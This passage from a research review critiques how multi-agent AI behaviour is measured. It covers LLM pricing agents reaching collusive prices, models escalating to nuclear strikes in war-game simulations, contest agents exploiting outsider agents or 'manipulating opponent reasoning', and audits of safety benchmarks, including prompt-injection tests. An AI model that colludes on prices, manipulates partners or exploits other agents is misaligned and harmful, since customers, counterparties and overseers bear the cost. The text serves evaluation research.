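*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) replies that common doubts about whether such collusion is practical need not apply to slightly more complex algorithms that also learn to model their rivals. *Reinforcement learning and collusion* gives mathematical conditions under which algorithms that use more information than the last price can reach a collusive equilibrium and never settle on the competitive one.

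Researchers can also separate collusion from poor learning by varying demand. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), algorithms with certain levels of patience lowered their prices in booms and kept them relatively high in downturns. A seller gains most from undercutting in a boom, when there are more customers to win, so colluding sellers would find high prices hardest to sustain then. Poor learning alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

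A price war among colluding algorithms doesn't show that one of them cheated. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues found that algorithms with limited information about their rivals started price wars after falls in demand as well as after cheating.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices in nearly the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could write plans for its next turn. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and could communicate only through their prices.

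One prompt told agents to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". Another reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. When asked, agents given the first prompt also said that undercutting sells more, so the prompts seem to have changed what the agents focused on. This resembles the large effect that a persona's layout had on cooperation rates.

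In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was 27.19, compared with a competitive profit of 22.29 and a monopoly profit of 33.75. The profit gain was therefore about 43%, although the average price was about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. The two measures can differ if some agents charge more than the monopoly price, or if the two sellers charge different prices.

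Fish and colleagues call these results collusion because they define it broadly, as any supra-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes collusion similarly. Under Calvano and colleagues' definition, agents collude only if they also deter undercutting.

Fish and colleagues looked for signs of deterrence. With the first prompt, an agent's price was on average about 0.10 lower for every 1.00 by which its rival's previous price was lower, and then took several rounds to recover. With the second prompt, the figure was 0.02. They interpret this as consistent with reward and punishment, but the response looks too weak to deter a price cut. Suppose both agents charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single round. Under the market's demand formula, it immediately gains about 0.028. If the rival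 responds at the higher of the two average rates, the agent that cut its price loses only about 0.011 over all later rounds, so the cut is still profitable.

The response to a large price cut might be harsher than this average. Forcing such a cut would be a better test, which would be easy because the researchers can restart a run from any round.

### What the written plans add

The agents' plans provide a kind of evidence that Q-learning tables don't. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, according to a similarity measure. About 60% of those 221 came from agents given the first prompt, which also led to higher prices.

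To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average. With a sentence about undercutting instead, it charged 0.038 less. Erasing the notes can't explain both results, so the plans influence prices.

This is good evidence that fear of a price war can raise prices, but weaker evidence that it caused most of the increase in the original runs. Fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned price wars. The average price with the second prompt was 1.69, and the increase of 0.039 is less than a fifth of the gap between that average and the competitive price.

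Fish and colleagues also changed the second prompt to tell agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. If fear of future punishment kept prices up, caring less about the future should have lowered them, as it did for the Q-learning algorithms. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689, and a plan was 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that the high prices are robust, and suggest that mentioning the future may have made the agents think about it more. But one of the main tests for collusion among Q-learning algorithms gave no evidence of collusion here. The instruction was mild, since even a very patient seller prefers to have its money sooner. A prompt that mentioned only the current round would be a clearer test.

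### Harm with or without collusion

Customers pay the same high price whether the sellers fear retaliation or have failed to find a more profitable one. In the GPT-5.2 runs, the average price was about 22% above the competitive level. The profit gain is a poor measure of this harm because it falls once prices pass the monopoly level. If both sellers in the simulated market charged 2.30, the profit gain would be 19%, compared with 27% if they both charged 1.55. Researchers who want to measure harm to customers should therefore report prices as well.

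The right remedy for high prices still depends on their cause. If the algorithms have explored too little, a seller can earn more by improving its own, and Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop algorithms that perform very badly. However, firms may be slow to notice the problem if their rivals' algorithms have also explored too little and everyone's profits are high. A marketplace could also give algorithms data on what other prices would have earned, which Banchio and Mantegazza show can remove spontaneous coupling. If prices are high because the rival's response deters undercutting, a seller has no such profit incentive to change its algorithm.

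Evidence of punishment would not necessarily establish illegal collusion, because competition policy typically targets explicit agreements. Sellers may not even know what their algorithms are doing. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user into collusion if it helped set prices, and its answer was no. Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulation of the firm's market, which they could not do with a human manager.

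## Simulated crises: escalation scores for language-model agents

Governments have begun trying out language models for military planning, so researchers use simulations to test safely how the models would handle international crises. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) built an early simulation of this kind in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They gave each model an escalation score, a weighted count of the actions its agents took.

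Eight agents, all running on the same model, each lead a fictional nation for 14 turns. On each turn an agent writes down its private reasoning, then chooses up to three actions from a fixed list and sends any messages it likes. A separate language model summarises the consequences before the next turn. The list has 27 options in six categories:

| Category | Weight | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
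| De-escalation | −2 | 6 | Start peace negotiations |
| Status quo | 0 | 2 | Wait |
| Posturing | 4 | 7 | Form an alliance |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 | 6 | Publicly criticise a nation |
| Violent escalation | 28 | 4 | Launch a full invasion |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 | 2 | Launch a full nuclear attack |

A nation that opens peace talks (−2), forms an alliance (+4) and criticises a rival (+12) scores 14 for that turn. The researchers averaged these scores across nations. The agents never saw the points assigned to each action.

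They tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident at all. With ten runs of each, this made 150 simulations. These are the results for the third scenario, which they called neutral:

| Model | Average score | Violent acts per run | Nuclear strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 16.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0 | 0 |
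| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues concluded that all five models showed some form of escalation, often in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps. They urged governments to be very cautious about using such models.

### How the weights decide the ranking

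Under these weights, five public criticisms count as much as one nuclear attack. Suppose agent A criticises its rivals six times and does nothing else, while agent B waits peacefully and then launches a single nuclear attack. The second and third rows use invented weights:

| Weight of a criticism and of a nuclear attack | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 60 (the published weights) | 72 | 60 |
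| 2 and 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 12 and 600 | 72 | 600 |

Agent A ranks as more escalatory unless a nuclear attack counts at least six times as much as a criticism. No experiment can show which weights are right, because they depend on a judgement about how many criticisms are as bad as one nuclear attack.

The same thing happens in the real results. The difference between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4-Base's scores is within the margin of error, but GPT-4-Base launched 17 times as many nuclear strikes. Doubling the nuclear weight to 120 would give GPT-3.5 a score of about 21.5 and GPT-4-Base about 30.

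Llama-2-Chat has the lowest score in the table, less than half of GPT-4's, even though its agents committed violent acts and GPT-4's didn't. One reason is that GPT-4's agents took more actions, roughly 760 per run including messages, compared with about 240 for Llama-2-Chat. Rivera and colleagues evidently considered more than the score, since they named GPT-4 among the models most averse to escalation and Llama-2 among the most prone to it.

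About 60% of GPT-4's score, after subtracting de-escalation, came from posturing. This category includes forming alliances and sharing intelligence about threats, so nations can raise their scores by cooperating. A nation that negotiates a trade deal and forms two alliances scores 6, which is more than GPT-4's nations averaged on the first turn (4.85). Rivera and colleagues took positive first-turn scores as a sign of initial escalation, but nations that were mostly forming alliances could also have positive scores.

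### What else could raise the score

The list of actions is weighted towards high scores. An agent that chose three actions at random every turn, excluding messages, would average about 37 if it had nuclear weapons and 25 if it didn't. All five models scored below this random baseline in every scenario. About 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear strikes, roughly what random choice would produce. It committed other violent acts less often than chance would predict, so it wasn't choosing entirely at random, but much of its apparent aggression could be due to chance.

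Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, provide some support for this explanation. They reran the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and varied its temperature, which controls how random its output is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score from 6.37 to 3.33. A less random agent would score lower on this list even with the same aims.

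Some of GPT-4-Base's recorded reasoning came from fiction. One agent reproduced the opening text of *Star Wars* before proposing a defence agreement and peace talks, and another addressed its strategy to Morpheus, a character in *The Matrix*. The model's best-known line, about having nuclear weapons and therefore using them, may also be imitation rather than a considered plan. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear strikes in any of the three scenarios, but Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* attributed that line to GPT-4 instead of GPT-4-Base and reported that all five models were willing to recommend nuclear weapons.

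The scenario text also encouraged conflict. Even in the neutral scenario, one nation, Orange, had the stated goal of regaining its historic borders by all available means, including military intervention. When Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. Its average escalation score did not change significantly, so the effect was visible in a simple count of these actions but not in the score.

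Finally, the agents had nothing real to lose. The list described a nuclear attack as catastrophic for the target and a possible source of territory, and the only harm it gave for the attacker was the end of relations with the target. The standard prompt told agents that their actions had real-world consequences. Two tests changed only what the agents read about the stakes, and neither made a significant difference to the average score. One told them that it was only a simulation, and the other warned them that a nuclear strike on their nation would shut them down permanently.

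### Comparisons with human players

People who play war games don't face real casualties either, so comparing models with people helps show whether the lack of real stakes explains the models' behaviour. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulating teams of experts. Both groups played through the same crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan.

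The game had 21 possible actions over two moves. For 16 of them, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the researchers could have missed modest differences. These counts also treat all actions as equal and don't show which ones differed. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon select targets.

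The researchers also measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. Longer simulated discussions made the models more aggressive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts with no discussion, and longer discussions brought them closer to the experts. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts. Whether a model appears more aggressive than the experts can therefore depend on the length of the simulated discussion.

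A comparison like this can test whether a model is a good substitute for experts in one game. These models failed an important part of that test, because describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, personas can have large effects. The comparison can't show what the models would recommend as advisers, because the researchers had asked them to imitate people. Even a perfect match would not show that either group would behave the same way in a real crisis.

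### Payne's nuclear games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models lead two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of games. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening to destroy cities. The table shows how often each model reached each level, counting a game against itself as two:

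| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne concluded that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not impede the models, and told Axios that they were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

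The 95% figure depends on counting whole games rather than individual choices. Payne lists 28 turns on which a model used nuclear weapons and the game continued. Even if both sides had also used them on the last turn of every game, nuclear use would account for 70 of about 650 choices, or 11%. An average game contained about 31 choices, so an independent 9% chance of nuclear use at each choice would lead to at least one use in 95% of games of that length.

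Some of the recorded escalation was also accidental. Each time a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that a more severe one would occur instead. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, and only Gemini chose all-out war. An accident could also turn a threat into a tactical strike, so the 95% figure may include some strikes that no model chose.

The rules rewarded escalation too. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect only after someone had used a tactical weapon. Nuclear combat weakened both sides' forces, but the game ended in mutual destruction only if both launched all-out attacks on the same turn. A side that made a concession would usually lose ground, which may be why no model made one. Payne found the lack of concessions puzzling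 and suggested that training might have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they might have thought any concession would ruin their reputation.

The scenario text pushed in the same direction. One scenario said that success required "decisive nuclear action" and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. The leaders' profiles resembled Kennedy and Khrushchev, and one described its leader as unpredictable and the leader's style as "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated that phrase when explaining its strategy, so part of what Payne calls Gemini's "madman" personality came from the brief.

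Payne replies to this kind of objection that the models behaved very differently with the same profiles and scenarios, and kept their distinctive styles whichever side they played. This is good evidence that the models differ. But the rules and instructions they share could still raise the level of escalation for all of them, and the 95% figure is a claim about that level.

Another objection, in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), is that models may not understand stakes as people do. That would explain why they treated nuclear strikes as ordinary moves, but it would do little to reassure anyone relying on their advice. A more informative test would be to change the rules so that any nuclear use loses the game. Models that were following the game's incentives should then stop using nuclear weapons, and continued strikes would be much stronger evidence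 of a dangerous tendency.

GPT-5.2's behaviour varied widely between scenarios. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Payne attributes this mainly to time pressure, but acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of those other differences.

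### Testing one decision at a time

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked for single decisions to avoid the build-up of a long game. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers, and it was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all.

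These figures can't show whether Payne's models were unusually aggressive, because the models, options and incentives all differed. A single run is also weak evidence of how a model will answer. When the researchers gave each prompt about escalation five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

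The differences between models on one subject didn't carry over to another. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation, but none did on whether a country should build nuclear weapons. If the escalation results reflected a general hawkishness, some pairs should have differed on nuclear weapons too.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the effect of the prompt's language. It gives a model nine fixed rounds of rising tension and asks it to choose only the tenth action. Only the language changes, so the strategic situation can't explain differences in the model's choices. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

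### From a score to a prediction

Researchers can use escalation scores to compare models that face the same scenario, rules and settings, if they run the scenario many times and report the grave acts separately. Predicting what a model will do in a defence ministry is much harder, because the ministry will write its own prompts.

Elbaum and Panter see this as a reason for optimism. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked Mistral-7B to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result shows that users can steer a model towards restraint, but it comes from one small model in one scenario. If so few words can lower the score that much, a careless or aggressive prompt might raise it just as easily. Rivera and colleagues' call for caution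 therefore seems better supported, even though their scores don't predict how often a model would recommend war.

Before using an escalation score to predict a model's behaviour outside the simulation, researchers would need evidence that the two are linked. They could score several models, have each one draft options for officers in realistic planning exercises, and ask judges who don't know the scores to rate how escalatory the drafts are. If the models with higher scores also gave more escalatory advice, across different crises and differently worded requests, that would be some evidence that the score predicts their behaviour in use.

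## Multi-agent safety tests: what their scores measure

Rivera and colleagues simulated crises in which the same model controlled all eight nations. Deployed agents will also meet agents that other people built, and a model that does well with copies of itself may do badly with other agents. Researchers have therefore developed more general tests of whether agents cooperate and avoid harm. Many of these tests reduce an agent's behaviour to one score, which developers can use to compare models.

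### Cooperation scored by payoff

Melting Pot is a collection of games from Google DeepMind that tests trained agents with partners they have never encountered. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that agents that train together may become "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior", so their success within the group is weak evidence of how they would behave with other agents. The agents under test are called focal agents. Their partners are background agents, which the designers trained to behave in particular ways. Focal agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

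*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four of the games. In the final round, the organisers ran entries from 23 teams in 51 scenarios the teams had not had access to. The organisers wanted to reward cooperative intelligence, which they defined as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". But each team's score left out the background agents' rewards. It was the average reward of the team's own focal agents, rescaled so that 1 matched the best earlier method.

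An invented example shows why this matters. Five focal agents meet one background agent that always cooperates, and each pair plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one defects):

| How the focal agents play | Reward per focal agent | Reward of background agent | Total for all six |
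|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 15 | 15 | 90 |
| Cooperate with each other, defect against the outsider | 16 | 0 | 80 |
| Defect against everyone | 8 | 0 | 40 |

The second policy would rank first by the contest's score, although it leaves the outsider with nothing and lowers the group's total. Agents that defect against everyone do badly because they also defect against each other, but agents that can recognise their own side avoid this loss.

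An agent gains less by exploiting partners that retaliate. If the background agent plays grim trigger and each pair plays ten rounds, a focal agent earns 30 from it by cooperating and only 13 by always defecting. The contest's public scenarios included partners like this, as well as unconditional cooperators and bots that did nothing. An entry's score therefore depended partly on the mixture of partners.

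### How the winning agents won

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules that the winning team wrote by hand for each game instead of training its agents. In a game about claiming territory, the team's agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beams. If a neighbour did not perform the same sequence, they treated it as an outsider and tried to get it within range of their weapon. Another of the top six teams wrote that players in this game "should be extremely aggressive", because a player that is killed never comes back.

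Some scenarios included aggressive bots, so some of these attacks may have been self-defence. But the winning team's rule identified outsiders by a missing signal, so it would apply equally to a bot that had done nothing hostile.

In a game about cleaning a river, some focal agents lined up to recognise each other. A background agent would start cleaning if it saw a focal agent clean, so they got one to start and then went off to eat apples. Among the 12 best entries, those with high scores often left the background agents with low rewards. The ranking held when the organisers recalculated it without the best and worst quarters of runs, which makes it more reliable but doesn't mean that it measures cooperation.

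In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results using the organisers' notes on which abilities each scenario called for, such as reciprocity or following conventions. They estimated seven of these abilities for each entry, along with a "base chance" that replaces any ability a scenario doesn't call for. Their model predicts a score by multiplying the seven resulting numbers. An entry with a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6 would score about 0.70 (0.95⁷) in a scenario that called for none of the abilities and about 0.44 (0.95⁶ × 0.6) in one that called only for reciprocity.

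High-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries had more ability in reciprocity and convention-following. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. The ability estimates need some caution because they come from the same focal rewards as the contest's score. An agent that tricks a reciprocating partner into cleaning the river could therefore earn a high estimate for reciprocity.

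### Language models among strangers

A successor contest in 2024 used Concordia, a text-based simulation in which a language model acting as game master decides what happens after each move. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes scenarios such as organising a strike, negotiating a defence pact between villages and haggling over fruit. All 25 teams used the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and competed by writing the code around it, so differences in score came from the agents' design or from chance.

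The organisers tried to choose scenarios in which an agent could do well for itself only by finding gains for everyone. In such scenarios, an agent's own reward is a reasonable proxy for cooperation. Haggling is unlikely to meet this condition fully. Suppose a merchant paid 2 coins for fruit that is worth 5 to the buyer. Any price in between produces a joint gain of 3 coins, but the merchant keeps 0.5 at a price of 2.5 and 2.5 at a price of 4.5. The merchant's reward therefore measures hard bargaining as well as the ability to reach a deal.

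On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.426, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from this baseline. An agent can use persuasion to find a deal that suits everyone or to talk a partner into a bad one, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Entrants described both approaches. The winning team's agent looked for common ground "while not forgetting personal expected profit", and an entry named peace_agent relied on "manipulating opponent reasoning".

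Recognising their own side helped agents succeed in Melting Pot, but not here. An agent that detected its own clones came 20th of 26 in the first phase, and one that looked for potential colluders came 23rd, both below the baseline. But an agent called FairAltruistic came 21st, so more generous agents did not always rank higher.

The ranking also changed when the top six agents played each other. Smith and colleagues mainly used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The first-phase leader, with 1588 points, came last by Elo in these games, and the agent that had been fourth, with 1564, won. Under the standard Elo formula, a 24-point lead means winning about 53% of the time, so chance could explain some of the reversal. The finalists also faced different partners, and an agent that cooperates well with one group may not do so with another. Repeating the first phase with the same partners would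 show how much of the change was due to chance.

### A guardrail that seemed to work

An agent's reward can rise because it creates value or because it takes more from its partner. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) distinguished these causes in a simulated market for hotel rooms and found that their first result was wrong.

In each conversation, one copy of a language model played a seller and another played a buyer. The buyer had a budget, an alternative offer, and a hidden value for each extra, such as breakfast or a view. After two rounds of questions, the seller made an offer. Zhu and Chang tested two guardrails that a marketplace might impose. One blocked talk about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives, information a seller could use to charge more. The other stopped sellers from forcing extras into the basic package, so buyers could decline them.

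The main outcome was welfare, meaning the buyer's gain plus the seller's profit:

welfare = value to the buyer − cost to the seller − value of the buyer's alternative

A guardrail that only lowers prices leaves total welfare unchanged, because the seller loses whatever the buyer saves. To raise welfare, it must lead to more sales or better-chosen packages.

The first version compared conversations that had both guardrails with conversations that had neither, using three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Welfare was higher with the guardrails at every size, but the two groups also differed in how sellers made offers. Unguarded sellers had to offer one package at one price, which the buyer could only accept or reject. Guarded sellers used a form with a basic package and separate extras, and a program then picked the best combination for the buyer.

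The form of an offer alone can create welfare. Suppose a room costs the seller 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer, breakfast costs 12 and is worth 5, and the buyer has no alternative. If the seller offers both only as a package for 110, the buyer refuses, and welfare is 0. If the seller offers them separately, at 95 for the room and 15 for breakfast, the buyer takes only the room, and welfare is 40. The seller asked for the same total both times, and no guardrail restrained it.

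Zhu and Chang then gave every seller the same form and every buyer the same program, so that only the guardrails differed. The table shows the average change in welfare across 30 buyers:

| Model size (parameters) | First version | Same form and program | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

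The effect fell by 92% for the smallest model and reversed for the middle one. Giving unguarded sellers the same form arguably removes part of the second guardrail's benefit, since that guardrail is meant to separate the extras. That is a fair reason to test the form as a separate policy, but not to credit the guardrails with choices that a program made for the buyer.

Even the remaining gain for the largest model is doubtful. The four buyers with the biggest gains improved by 229 on average, or 916 in total. The total gain across all 30 buyers was about 714, so the other 26 must have lost about 8 each on average. When Zhu and Chang ran the conversations for those four buyers three more times, the buyers' average gain fell to 37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. Some drop was likely because they had picked these buyers for their extreme results. But differences between repeated runs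 also made up half of the variation in this check, even though they had set the model to produce fairly predictable text.

Testing the guardrails also requires a seller that tries to exploit the buyer, and the "self-interested" sellers may not have tried. In a small check with three buyers, Zhu and Chang told some sellers to pursue profit more forcefully. These sellers asked more probing questions but earned 33.8 on average, compared with 57.5 under the standard prompt. Six conversations per prompt are too few to show that the more forceful prompt lowers profit. Still, the researchers had no good evidence that their sellers were seeking profit, and without such sellers they could not measure how the guardrails affect profit-seeking.

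Finally, they replaced the model with scripted sellers whose aims they knew. Adding both guardrails had these effects:

| Scripted seller | Buyer's gain | Seller's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always maximises profit | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces in extras that cost more than they are worth | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

The profit-maximising seller took all the gains from trade, but it already sold each buyer the best package because that package produced the largest gains. The guardrails helped its buyers, but the seller lost more than they gained. The guardrails raised total welfare only when the seller was wasteful. Judged by the buyers' gains alone, they would seem to work equally well in both cases.

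Zhu and Chang call the first result invalid and the corrected one inconclusive, and they do not claim that guardrails fail. They tested only small models from one family, and each model traded only with copies of itself, so stronger models or groups of different models might behave differently.

### When "always unsafe" beats real models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four tests of agent safety on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. None of the four measures how agents treat each other. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. AgentHarm checks whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo check whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads.

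R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable answers had a lower F1, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the program only 0.5.

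The same problem can affect tests that ask a model to spot collusion between agents. If 80% of the test conversations are collusive, a model that always answers "collusion" gets an F1 score of 0.89.

An agent can also get a good safety score because it is incapable or passive. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Of the 18 models that completed the three main tests, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89. Yet in R-Judge it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of the 18. Tests of interacting agents can also give passive agents good scores. In Rivera and colleagues' simulated crises, an agent that chose "wait" on every turn would have an escalation score of 0, lower than the score of any of the five models.

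Wang and colleagues also found that conclusions drawn from a few models can change when more are tested. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many comparisons of interacting agents include only five to eight models, so their conclusions could change in the same way.

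After adjustment for the models' general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This is convergent evidence, because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. It is no reason to expect the models to treat other agents well. The correlation doesn't apply to tests of interacting agents, where a model's score may also depend on its partners.

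### Labels for failures between agents

Some researchers classify failures instead of scoring rewards. The best-known scheme for teams of language-model agents is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts failures into 14 types under three headings, one of which is "inter-agent misalignment". In AI safety, "misalignment" usually means that a system's aims differ from what people want, so readers could easily think the heading means that the agents had conflicting aims.

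The types under the heading suggest otherwise. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists six, with the share of failures that each accounts for:

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| An agent's action doesn't match its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| An agent restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores another's input | 1.9% |
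| An agent withholds information | 0.8% |

The most common type can happen to an agent working alone. Only the last two types look like acts against another agent, and they make up about 8% of the category. Even an agent that "withholds" information may not have recognised that its partner needed it.

Later papers interpret the heading in different ways. *ToMAS* (2026) takes it to mean that agents fail to keep track of each other's roles, knowledge or intentions. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) includes "conflicting objectives" under it, though these are not among the six types. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to a case of too much agreement, in which pressure to agree silenced a correct minority view.

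Cemri and colleagues had three experts independently label 15 records, and their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If chance alone would give 20% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means the experts agreed about 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that trained people can apply the labels consistently. It does not show that the agents' aims differed, because the experts were not judging that.

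Agreement among a few experts does not guarantee that automatic labels are reliable. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled the full set of 1,642 records. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models can assign different specific causes to the same failure, even when given the same material and definitions.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a run to have several labels, since failures often have several causes. But it examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so a behaviour that is often labelled may not be a cause of failure. If agents agreed too early in 60% of failed runs and also in 60% of successful ones, early agreement would not explain why some runs failed.

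To find out whether the agents' aims differ, researchers have to change the test and run it again. Suppose one agent has a customer's deadline and never mentions it to the agent that books the courier. Researchers could have the second agent ask for the deadline. If the first agent gives it, the omission was probably an oversight. They could also reward the first agent for late deliveries in some runs. If it omits the deadline more often in those runs, the omission is probably strategic.

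### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to run trivial agents through the test before any real ones: one that does nothing, one that acts at random, one that always gives the same answer and one that exploits every outsider. If any of them scores well, the test has a problem. But researchers will think of only some of the ways to cheat, so a test that passes this check may still measure the wrong thing.

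Comparing a judge with a trivial rule can also show how much the judge adds. In Im's study of customer-service agents, a rule that compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one caught all 11 of the forbidden changes that language-model judges had mostly missed. The strongest judge also caught all 11 when given the company's policy, but it then failed most of the correct episodes, much as a program that labels every episode "unsafe" would. The rule requires someone to record in advance whether each task calls for a change, and a live service rarely has that information.

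Researchers can also include agents whose aims they know, as Zhu and Chang did with their scripted sellers. A measure of conflict should rise when they add a saboteur and stay low when they add an agent that is merely clumsy. But scripted agents behave less naturally than real ones, so this test can show that a measure detects conflict but not how often real agents engage in it.

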